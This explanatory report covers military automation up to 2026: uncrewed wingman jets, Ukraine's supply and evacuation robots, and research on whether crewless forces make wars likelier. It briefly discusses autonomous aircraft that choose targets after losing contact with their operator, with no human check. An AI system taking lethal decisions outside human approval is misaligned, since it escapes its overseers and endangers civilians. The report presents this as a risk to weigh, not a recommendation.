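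The FQ-42 and FQ-44 also take off and land on runways. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese missiles could damage the nearest runways or destroy jets parked beside them. Moving the jets farther back would lengthen each flight and reduce the number of sorties, as it does for crewed aircraft. Some uncrewed jets can operate without a runway, such as the Valkyrie, made by the American company Kratos. It can take off from a rail with a rocket's help and land by parachute, but people then have to collect it and prepare it for another flight.

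CCAs could reduce the work for maintainers in peacetime. Crewed fighters wear out largely in training, because pilots need regular flights to keep their skills. Software doesn't need practice flights, so the Air Force could store many CCAs and fly only a few. In wartime, each CCA would still need people to fuel, arm and repair it. Robots may do some of this work, but the Air Force will need most of those people for the first 150 CCAs.

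If an operator has to approve each shot, an enemy can stop a CCA from firing by jamming its data link. The Air Force could let the software finish an attack that a person had already approved, much as terminal guidance does for an FPV drone. If the software could also choose new targets after losing contact, jamming would no longer stop the aircraft from firing, but no person would have checked those targets.

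The last limit is the supply of crewed fighters to lead the CCAs. The Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. If 54% of its roughly 180 F-22s can fly on a given day, the average for all fighters, about 97 could direct 194 CCAs at two each. That is enough for the first 150. With the same share ready, a fleet of 1,000 CCAs would need about 270 lead fighters in the air at once, almost half of the Air Force's 590 flyable fighters. Many of those 590 are older F-15s and F-16s that it does not plan to use as leaders. By then, the supply of crewed fighters could well limit how many CCAs can fly, unless each leads more than two or people direct them from elsewhere.

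### One pilot, copied a thousand times

The Air Force can copy a trained program into every jet that can run it, so heavy losses would not fill the force with novices. It can also update the whole fleet with a lesson from one flight.

The Air Force has tried to make the software easy to swap by owning the rules for how it connects to the aircraft, so any of the six suppliers' programs should run on either jet. Forecast International reports that in test flights early in 2026, the companies switched control of an aircraft from one program to another in mid-air.

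Copies of a program also share its flaws, so a false radar signal that confuses one jet will work against every jet running the same program until someone fixes the flaw. Human pilots have different habits, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the danger. Suppose that a fleet of 200 jets normally loses 1% of its aircraft per sortie, that the enemy has a 20% chance of having found a flaw in any given program, and that such a flaw raises the loss rate to 10% for the jets running that program. The table compares a fleet that uses one program with a fleet split equally between two unrelated programs, with each jet flying one sortie.

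| | About 2 jets lost | About 11 jets lost | About 20 jets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program in every jet | 80% chance | – | 20% chance |
| Two programs, half the fleet each | 64% chance | 32% chance | 4% chance |

The average loss is the same in both cases, 5.6 jets. Using two programs makes very heavy losses in a single day much less likely, and it leaves the Air Force with a working program to copy into the other half of the fleet. The benefit would be smaller if both companies had trained their programs in similar simulators against similar opponents, because the programs might then share flaws.

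Choosing one main supplier in 2027 will therefore simplify testing but increase this risk. The Air Force can reduce it by keeping a second supplier's program ready, which its contracts allow. It would also need to fly the second program enough to trust it in a war.

### Wingmen or replacements?

Some people expect software to replace fighter pilots altogether. Michael Byrnes argued in 2014 that an autonomous fighter would beat a crewed one because it could observe, decide and shoot faster. Elon Musk told an Air Force audience in 2020 that the age of the fighter jet had passed.

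The case for autonomous combat aircraft has since become stronger. Software has won simulated dogfights and flown real ones safely. It can turn harder than a human pilot, who usually loses consciousness at somewhat more than nine times the force of gravity. A jet without a cockpit, oxygen or an ejection seat can be smaller and cheaper, and a commander can send it on missions too dangerous for a crew. Above all, an air force can copy its best software pilot overnight, while training a human flight leader takes five years.

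The leaders of the US Air Force and others who expect software to remain a wingman reply that manoeuvring is only part of the job. A flight leader also has to decide whether a strange radar contact is an enemy or an airliner, notice that an easy target may be bait, and change the plan when half the formation is lost. Penney stresses that experienced pilots can adapt to an unpredictable opponent. Software trained in a simulator has faced the opponents its designers thought of. A person is also easier to hold responsible for a wrongful attack.

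The tests up to December 2026 fit either view. The software flew well in all of them, but people chose or approved the targets in every real missile firing for which the testers explained who did what. No test combined jamming, deception and a determined enemy. The results show that software can take over much of a wingman's work, but they provide little evidence about whether it could lead.

The two sides often overlook that a person can approve targets without sitting in a fighter, as the operator in the Australian radar aircraft did. If the data links this requires keep working in war, an air force could keep human judgement and still need far fewer fighter pilots. If the enemy can cut long-range links, either someone has to be close enough to use a short-range link that is hard to jam, or the software has to decide alone. The case for a pilot in a nearby cockpit therefore depends largely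 on how well data links survive, which no peacetime exercise can fully test.

For now, the Air Force is planning for more crewed fighters as well as CCAs. It is developing the F-47, a crewed fighter meant to lead CCAs. The Aviationist's *USAF Fighter Fleet Is Below Congressional Minimum* (2026) reports a goal of 1,558 combat fighters by 2035, compared with about 1,271 in 2026 on what appears to be the same measure. At 1.25 pilots per fighter, a common planning ratio, the extra 287 aircraft would need about 360 more pilots. If the Air Force carries out both plans, it will need more fighter pilots in 2035 than in 2026, when it already has too few.

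## Automated supply, 2011 to 2026: robots that carry, load and evacuate

An uncrewed jet still needs fuel, missiles and spare parts, which people have to bring to its base. Armies need far more supplies. Finabel (2025), a centre that helps European armies work together, treats supply as vital to how far and how long an army can operate.

In late August 1944 the US Third Army, advancing across France, needed about 400,000 gallons of petrol a day. On 30 August it received 32,000, and its tanks soon stopped. The Allies had plenty of petrol in Normandy but could not move enough of it forward. On its best day, a truck route called the Red Ball Express used nearly 6,000 trucks to carry 12,342 tons of supplies. The trucks themselves burned more than 300,000 gallons a day.

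### The people behind each fighter

The historian John McGrath calculated in *The Other End of the Spear* (2007) that combat troops made up about 39% of the American army in Europe in 1945 and about 28% of the force in Iraq in 2005, counting contractors. For each combat soldier there were about one and a half other people in 1945 and two and a half in 2005. Aircraft need even more support. The Reaper patrol that The Guardian described had 77 maintenance workers for 14 pilots.

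The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2009 that American fuel use had risen from about one gallon per soldier per day in the Second World War to 22 in Iraq and Afghanistan. Artillery shells add to the supply load. Ukraine fired about 6,000 a day in the summer of 2022, which at 45 kilograms each weighed 270 tonnes.

Drivers carrying these supplies in Iraq and Afghanistan faced bombs and ambushes. The US Army Environmental Policy Institute reported in 2009 that attacks on fuel and water convoys had killed or wounded more than 3,000 soldiers and contractors in five years. In 2007 the army suffered one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 39 in Iraq. The institute attributed 10% to 12% of all army casualties to resupply, so even a completely driverless supply system would not have prevented most casualties.

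### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

The US Marine Corps sent two uncrewed K-MAX cargo helicopters to Afghanistan in late 2011. Each carried its load on a hook beneath it and flew a programmed route, usually at night. An operator at the outpost could take over to place the load. The trial was meant to last six months, but the Marines kept extending it until 2014.

In 33 months the K-MAX helicopters flew about 1,900 missions and carried 4.5 million pounds (about 2,040 tonnes) of cargo, an average of about two missions and two tonnes a day. Assuming, for illustration, that a road convoy carried 150 tonnes, they replaced about 14 convoys, which at the 2007 rate would have suffered less than one casualty in total. The helicopters probably prevented more casualties than this, because convoys to remote outposts carried less and used some of the worst roads.

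One K-MAX crashed in June 2013 after its load began to swing, and the other kept flying. The trial ended because American forces were leaving, and the Marines never bought a fleet. The aircraft had worked, but it was needed less as the number of outposts fell.

### Cargo drones, driverless trucks and boats

The Marines later bought a much smaller machine, the TRV-150, which lifts about 68 kilograms and flies about 14 kilometres. It would need 16 flights to move what a K-MAX carried on an average mission. Larger aircraft are in development, and in October 2025 the American manufacturer Sikorsky showed a Black Hawk helicopter with cargo doors in place of its cockpit.

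Small loads are enough for a few soldiers in a trench. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that heavy drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of Ukraine's most forward positions.

Driverless trucks could carry much more. Luber and Navas (2025) argue in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* that autonomous ground vehicles can transform American military logistics. The US Army tested convoys in which a soldier drives the first truck and several driverless ones follow. This removes most of the drivers but still exposes the one in front. Going without a lead driver is harder. Steckler points out that Waymo's driverless taxis keep to roads the company has checked, struggle in some weather and still need help from remote staff. Roads in a war zone may have new craters every day, so earlier checks could quickly go out of date.

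The US Army has set up an office called Mission Autonomy, whose tasks include resupply and casualty evacuation. Bidochko notes that two earlier army robot programmes stalled over cost or survivability.

The Marines have tested a low, uncrewed cargo boat modelled on drug smugglers' craft. In July 2026, Ukraine used an uncrewed boat to land an armed ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot was sent to fight, but such a boat can also land supplies.

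### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine has automated more front-line supply than any other country, largely because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that its front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Trucks bring supplies to points behind the front, and smaller vehicles take them closer. Soldiers used to carry them the rest of the way on foot, but drones now watch that last stretch constantly.

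The usual replacement is a low, remotely controlled vehicle on tracks or wheels. It carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026). The Ukrainian defence ministry's monthly totals, which 24 Kanal and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* report, show how quickly their use has spread:

| 2026 | Robot missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
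| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

In two days of November, Ukraine's robots made more trips than the K-MAX helicopters had made in 33 months.

The count covers supply and evacuation missions that the ministry has confirmed. Units earn points for each mission, which they can spend on equipment, so they have a strong reason to report their missions. The number of units using robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, while the average unit's missions stayed at just over 60 a month. The growth in missions up to May therefore came from more units taking part, some of which may have used robots earlier without reporting it.

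Officials' targets far exceed these results. In April 2026 the defence minister called for robots to take over all front-line supply, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. The ministry has not said what share of supply robots handle nationally. In parts of the Pokrovsk sector robots handled about 90% of supply, and Bidochko gives a similar share for one drone regiment. These units adopted robots early or had little choice, so the average for the whole front is probably much lower.

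Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* puts deliveries at 2,000 robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. The ministry planned to order another 25,000 in the first half of 2026, and by early July it had contracts for more than 22,000, according to 24 Kanal's *Понад 16 600 місій за червень*. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* reports that President Zelensky's target is to build at least 50,000 in 2026. Robots under contract have not necessarily reached the front, and those that do may last less than a week.

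### How long a robot lasts

Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot battalion, told RBC-Ukraine in November 2026 that the average robot completes five or six missions. That implies a loss rate of about 18% per mission, slightly higher than the Lightning Bug's over Asia.

Loss rates vary widely from place to place. Near Pokrovsk, supply robots lasted two trips on average. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in 60 missions, one of them through an operator's mistake. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes conditions in which four in five robots fail to arrive, but also one robot that made 18 trips in a month.

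Photographs are not a useful check on these estimates, because few people photograph a wrecked robot while under drone attack. By April 2026, researchers who count losses from published images had found only 207 destroyed or disabled Ukrainian robots. At Pavlov's average, Ukraine would have lost more than 4,000 in the first three months of the year alone.

If Pavlov's average holds for the whole front, November's missions used up about 5,800 robots, a pace of 69,000 a year. If factories met the target of 50,000, each robot would have to last seven or eight trips to sustain that many missions. Pavlov says the army needs more than 50,000.

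### Supplying one brigade

The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later, according to Bidochko. If a brigade's forward positions need 300 tons a month, robots would have to deliver ten tons a day. At 200 kilograms a load, that takes 50 trips a day, or 1,500 a month.

The Insider says the state's payment for a dead soldier, about $340,000, would buy and deploy around 35 robots, so a simple one costs roughly $10,000. The number that the brigade has to replace depends almost entirely on the loss rate:

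| Trips per robot | Where the figure comes from | Loss rate per trip | Robots lost a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Near Pokrovsk | 50% | 750 | $7.5 million |
| 5.5 | Pavlov's average | 18% | 273 | $2.7 million |
| 30 | Company in the 92nd Brigade | 3% | 50 | $0.5 million |

The brigade would also need extra trips to replace loads lost on the way. For comparison, a manufacturer told Bidochko's source in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month, which falls between the last two rows.

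The estimate of 1,500 trips may be too high. It equals a fifth of the missions Ukraine recorded in January 2026, which is a lot even for a brigade with its own robot battalion. If each robot carried 300 kilograms, 1,000 trips would be enough, and losses would fall by a third.

Pavlov reckons that ten people would have to carry one robot's load, so six missions spare "at least 60 people" from death or injury. But 60 is the number of journeys avoided, and most porters would have survived theirs. At a hypothetical 2% risk of death or injury per journey, the robot would have prevented about one casualty, which is still a very good return on $10,000.

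The ministry makes the same assumption when it describes 22,000 missions as 22,000 occasions on which a robot saved lives. Another common claim is that robots have cut casualties by up to 30%. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* attributes this claim to the General Staff. Bidochko says the figure comes from a 2024 model of what systematic use of robots could achieve.

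### Bringing back the wounded

The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Elsewhere, evacuation remains a small part of the robots' work. Ukraine's National Guard used robots to deliver 1,477 tonnes of cargo and evacuate 113 wounded between January and early June 2026, according to InternetUA. If each load weighed 200 kilograms, the robots evacuated one casualty for every 65 cargo trips.

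Losing a robot on the return leg is also worse in evacuation than in supply, because a supply robot has already made its delivery by then, while an evacuation robot is carrying a wounded soldier. If the danger is the same in both directions, the risk on the return leg is about one in ten at a loss rate of 18% per round trip, and almost three in ten at the Pokrovsk rate. Because of this risk, some units fit an armoured capsule.

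One evacuation may use up several robots. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones and artillery attacking these missions. After losing six robots in earlier attempts, a medical battalion reached a wounded soldier in November 2025, 33 days after the injury. The seventh robot hit a mine and drove the last 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel, and the soldier survived.

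Sending a crew can be worse than sending a robot. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes a driver who died when a drone hit his armoured vehicle on the way to a casualty. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same casualty. CEPA puts the average wait for evacuation at a week, so neither crews nor robots can reach many of the wounded in time.

### Radio links, mud and operators

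The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* calls the control link the biggest constraint on ground robots. Many early models were designed for a range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area drones watch. A vehicle close to the ground also loses its radio signal behind every rise in the terrain. To stay connected, units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and Starlink satellite terminals. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new jammers against Starlink.

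The Russian army lost access to Starlink in Ukraine in February 2026 and went back mostly to radio links, so some operators now have to stay close to their robots, which removes much of the benefit of using them. The head of a Russian drone research centre complained that commanders were afraid of losing expensive robots and found it easier to risk a soldier.

Terrain stops robots even where nobody is shooting at them. In November 2026 a photographer found Ukrainian soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside a main road. Mud, craters and rubble also stop robots closer to the front, where nobody can safely walk out to free them.

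The slow pace ties up operators. A robot can travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, but one evacuation near Pokrovsk covered about 24 kilometres in 12 hours. If an average supply trip takes six hours, the brigade's 50 daily trips need 300 hours at the controls, or 25 operators working 12-hour shifts, plus the people who load and repair the robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) finds that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Remote operation does let the operator survive the loss of the vehicle.

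Operators may be easier to find for ground robots than for FPV drones. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, a commander in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade says that ground robots need no extensive specialised training and that his crews learn partly on real missions. Driving the same route repeatedly also suits software better than chasing a moving target. If software could follow the route and bring the robot home after a lost signal, one operator might manage several robots. The head of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems now in combat are truly autonomous.

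### The loads that robots do not carry

If every mission in November had carried 200 kilograms of cargo, Ukraine's robots would have moved about 6,400 tonnes that month, which two 50-wagon freight trains could carry. Trains and large trucks, nearly all with drivers, still bring supplies most of the way. Robots have taken over the last and most dangerous stretch, sparing drivers and porters the risk, but they have nothing to carry if a brigade's trucks do not arrive.

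Robots also add repair work. A brigade that uses hundreds of them needs batteries, spare tracks, and mechanics near the front. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has fitted some robots with towing gear to recover damaged ones, but people still do the repairs. In 1944 Japan's navy had enough aircrew on paper but too few maintenance men, and an army could likewise end up with enough robots and too few mechanics. Bidochko warns that an army fighting far from home would have to bring its spare parts and repair teams with it.

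On air bases, engineers have tested robot arms that connect fuel hoses and drones that inspect an aircraft's skin. People still load most weapons, trace electrical faults and change engines. How much a robot helps depends on which job it takes over. On the carrier that Jewell studied, a refuelling robot would have added no sorties, because fuelling was not the limit. A robot that loaded laser-guided bombs could have raised the limit from 60 sorties to 70, at which point pilots' time would have become the limit.

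None of these machines makes fuel, so even driverless tanker trucks could not have kept the Luftwaffe's schools open in 1944. The schools closed because the synthetic oil plants had stopped producing.

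## Does fighting without crews make wars larger or more frequent? The argument from 2001 to 2026

Supply robots and Reaper drones keep porters and pilots out of danger. Many scholars and officials fear that governments will therefore use force more often. The worry grew with the American drone campaign that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In 2002 President George W. Bush authorised a drone strike that killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, the first known use of an armed drone for this purpose, according to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022). The United States was not fighting a war in Yemen. It later launched hundreds of drone strikes against militants, mostly in Pakistan.

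### From fewer deaths to more wars

Public support for the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the deaths of soldiers as a political barrier to war, which autonomous weapons could lower. A leader might then use force over smaller disputes, or before exhausting diplomacy. The war might also last longer, because voters have less reason to demand an end to it when fewer of their soldiers are dying. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* adds that these weapons save money and equipment as well as lives.

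Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain the argument with a standard model of bargaining. In its simplest form, two states, A and B, are in dispute over something, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as shares of the province's value. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least p − a, which is what it expects from fighting. B will give up at most p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if

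p − a ≤ A's share ≤ p + b

The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of the war. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and war would cost each side 20%. Any settlement that gives A between 40% and 80% is then better for both than fighting. If drones cut A's cost to 5%, the range narrows to 55–80%.

Suppose A already holds half of the province. It used to prefer keeping that half to fighting, but now it would rather fight. B can still prevent the war by offering 55%. In this model, lower losses from fighting give A a better deal but do not cause a war by themselves, as long as B understands what has changed.

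War needs a further cause, such as a disagreement about who would win. Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts A's chance at only 50%:

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 5% | 20% | 65% | 70% | Yes, barely |
| 5% | 5% | 65% | 55% | No |

Two sides that would both suffer heavy losses in a war can misjudge each other badly and still settle, but the same mistake leads to war when both would suffer only light losses. A state may also fight because it does not trust the other side to keep its promises.

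The argument assumes that leaders care about their soldiers' deaths, or at least about how voters react to them, and that those deaths make up a large part of the cost of war. It also assumes that uncrewed weapons lower that cost overall, even after the enemy has responded. If the weapons also do more damage to B, they raise b and widen the range again, so a very effective drone could make a settlement easier to reach.

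### What the public will support

In June 2014, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes and 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft against the Islamic State, a militant group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. That September, 39% favoured sending ground troops.

Polls like these do not show why people prefer drones, so Walsh and Schulzke ran experiments. In one, 1,000 Americans each compared five pairs of attack plans that varied at random in their weapon, target, purpose, chance of success and risk to civilians. People had a modest preference for drones over ground troops, but a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success affected their choices more. They showed no clear preference for drones over crewed aircraft, probably because Americans have grown used to wars in which few pilots die. Over Kosovo, for example, NATO kept its pilots fairly safe by having them fly high.

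In another experiment, people read a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, aircraft or paratroopers. The odds of giving the plan the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones in a representative sample of 1,000, and at least 35% lower in an online sample of 1,202. Walsh and Schulzke also looked for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. When they described risky operations that had peaceful alternatives, people wanted to try the peaceful option first, whichever weapon the plan involved.

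Even the modest preference for drones may partly reflect the conflict people imagine, because those who read about a drone strike may picture a different kind of conflict from those who read about paratroopers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the research in three experiments but told people that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and for ground troops was then the same.

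Europeans seem to share the preference for drones. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany for *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (2025) and found that respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional operations. Telling them that drones keep soldiers safe did not significantly change their support. This could mean that soldiers' safety matters less than the main argument assumes, or that people already knew drones have no crew. Moral and ethical objections did reduce support.

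Most of this research concerns strikes on terrorists, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that these scenarios may inflate approval. It also says observational studies often find public opposition to autonomous weapons, while American experiments suggest support depends on context.

A small shift in opinion can't decide whether a country fights unless the public is closely divided. More than 70% of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which used a large ground army. President Barack Obama's record is stronger evidence for the main argument than any of these surveys. He won election promising to withdraw troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, then greatly expanded drone strikes, and Congress hardly objected. Drones let him keep attacking militants while he brought soldiers home. Without them he might have attacked less, but he might instead have sent more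 crewed aircraft or commandos.

### Cheap threats

A government that can fight with few losses may not need to fight at all if its threats are believable. Theorists have usually argued that threats are more believable when they require a sacrifice, because a bluffing government will not make that sacrifice. The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks drones may reverse this. In a long war, she argues, the target mainly wants to know whether its opponent will keep going, and a state that loses no pilots can credibly threaten to bomb for years. In the model, the target would then concede more and both sides would avoid a war.

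Zegart surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. They found costly threats less convincing than the theory predicts. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, her argument concerns future uncrewed fighters used against states that have none. The survey recorded officers' opinions, which may differ from how a government responds to a threat.

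Iran's behaviour in 2026 counts against the theory, although the United States bombed it mainly with crewed aircraft. American losses were low enough for the bombing to continue, but Iran did not give in. After a month, the Stimson Center saw little sign of a decisive result, and Washington had sent marines and airborne troops to the region. The center's essay argues that bombing has lasting value only if ground forces exploit the disruption it causes. A government that bombs with few losses shows that it can keep bombing, but the enemy may still doubt that it will send ground troops.

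### Losing a machine

Drones might also make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference with 28 players who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

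All three crewed-aircraft teams chose to strike Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance of this split would have been one in 35. Players in the drone games made jokes, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone players still wanted to deter further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

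Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American military officers a similar story in a survey. They also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so a death alone did not explain the difference. Elected leaders might respond differently because they face voters. But President Donald Trump showed similar restraint in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. He pointed out that nobody had been in it, and the United States replied with a cyberattack.

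Drones may be shot down more often than crewed aircraft, which could offset the calmer response to losing them. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and governments send drones to places where they would not risk a crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten crewed aircraft are shot down in a decade and 30% of these incidents, or three, lead to retaliatory strikes. If drones raise the number of incidents to 30 but cut the chance of strikes to 5%, the total falls to 1.5. At these rates, drones would have to cause more than six times as many incidents as crewed aircraft to lead to more strikes.

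Small wars can also draw in great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it somewhat likely that wars between the great powers' allies and proxies will raise the risk of a larger war. They argue that AI gives leaders less time to decide, and that autonomous systems make it harder for a great power to restrain an ally or deny its own involvement. They do not estimate the size of the effect. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946, but that count is not evidence that drones caused any of them.

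### Precision

Drone operators can watch a target for hours and wait until civilians have left. Walsh and Schulzke report that most independent estimates put civilian deaths from American drone strikes under Bush and Obama at fewer than a thousand, far below the toll of the ground wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their experiments, people paid more attention to foreign civilians when no American soldiers were at risk.

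Precision does not help if the attacker has chosen the wrong target. Steckler reports that an airstrike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026 killed more than 175 children and teachers.

A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike could lead to more strikes. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* describes four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, and in all of them support for force fell as civilian deaths rose. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* suggests that public tolerance of precise, limited attacks encourages governments to rely on them. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but a government launches three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians die.

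### Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have used more drones than any countries before them, and by early 2026 their war had killed or wounded well over a million soldiers across both armies, according to outside estimates. Ukraine says its drones hit about 34,000 Russian soldiers in April 2026.

A country's own drones protect only the people they replace, not the infantry who still have to hold ground, and the enemy's drones make that job more dangerous. In the bargaining model, the cost a includes every way the enemy can kill A's people, so a may rise when both sides build drones.

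The war is weak evidence on whether drones cause governments to start wars. Russia invaded in 2022 with long columns of soldiers and vehicles, before small drones dominated the battlefield. Drones probably helped the war continue. They allowed Ukraine to defend its front despite having too few infantry, which made it less likely to accept Russia's terms, and they allowed Russia to keep bombing Ukrainian cities without losing crews.

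An attacker who expects automated defences should therefore be less confident of winning and less likely to invade. But if he invades anyway, these defences may keep both sides fighting for years because neither can break through.

In the war with Iran, by contrast, few Americans died, even though crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. Iran could damage American bases but could not kill many of the people attacking it. The comparison suggests that leaders can fight with few casualties on their own side when the enemy can do little to hit back, whether or not their aircraft have crews.

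### Will factories matter more than population?

If machines do the fighting, a country's power might depend more on its industry than on how many soldiers it can recruit. Steckler argues that the scale of production decides wars between near equals. The best evidence is Ukraine, which has about a quarter of Russia's population. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to build more than 4.5 million in 2025. China would gain most from such a change, since its companies supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones.

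But people still fly most of these drones. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, while it remained badly short of infantry. Drone factories need workers too. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. A country with few workers would have to pay much more for the same drones or automate its factories as well.

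A strong industry also helps little if the armed forces are slow to adopt what it makes. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

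Military culture and integration problems can delay the use of drones and AI even after a force has acquired them. From 2014 the US Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle, so units began deploying without it. The Army continued the programme until 2025, partly because it rewarded officers who reported success. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

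Some of these delays are useful, because testing finds faults before they kill soldiers. Yet in 2025 the Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74% in the staff of its testing office. Steckler warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to software could lower the threshold for conflict. He expects a total war with China to remove most of the barriers, but supplying missing components and reorganising the forces would still take time. A government that counted its factories but ignored these delays would overestimate its chance of winning, and in the bargaining model such a mistake can prevent a settlement.

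### Will small rich states and armed groups gain?

A small, rich country can buy drones more easily than it can find thousands of pilots. Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* cites reports that autonomous weapons made opponents more evenly matched in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, which has oil money and about ten million people, used imported drones to help defeat Armenia in 2020.

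A country that buys weapons depends on the seller, as the Gulf states found when their American interceptors ran low in 2026. A larger rival can also buy more of the same drones. Small states probably gain most against neighbours that have been slower to buy drones or anti-drone defences, and that advantage may not last.

Drones have given armed groups a cheap way to attack from the air. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They argue that war zones spread practical skills that are hard to learn from published information, such as how to avoid countermeasures. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks in Mexico began rising well before those reports.

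These groups still lack what a state needs to control territory against a determined army. They have mostly used drones to support their fighters and harass opponents, and rarely to force a government to give way.

### Will rulers need less consent?

Governments that need mass armies have often had to offer their people something in return. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. If machines replace soldiers, rulers may have less reason to share power or wealth. They would also have less to fear from troops who refuse to fire on a crowd.

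Perry World House makes a narrower claim about democracies, that drones let officials avoid public oversight when they use force. The best evidence for this is the American drone campaign, which lasted through two presidencies with little scrutiny from Congress, even when the opposing party controlled it. The government was also reluctant to say how many strikes it had launched or how many people they had killed.

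However, rulers did not need drones to fight without broad consent. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and has since fought long wars with volunteers. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses by paying large bonuses to recruits and punishing dissent. Machines have not removed the need for people, either. By the end of 2025, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, no weapon in Ukraine could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action.

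Uncrewed forces also depend on lawmakers and engineers, who never had much influence over armies of riflemen. Congress has to approve American defence spending, which reached about $1 trillion in 2026. Lawmakers have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone, so they can control such programmes when they want to. Engineers have some power as well. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and Google let the contract lapse.

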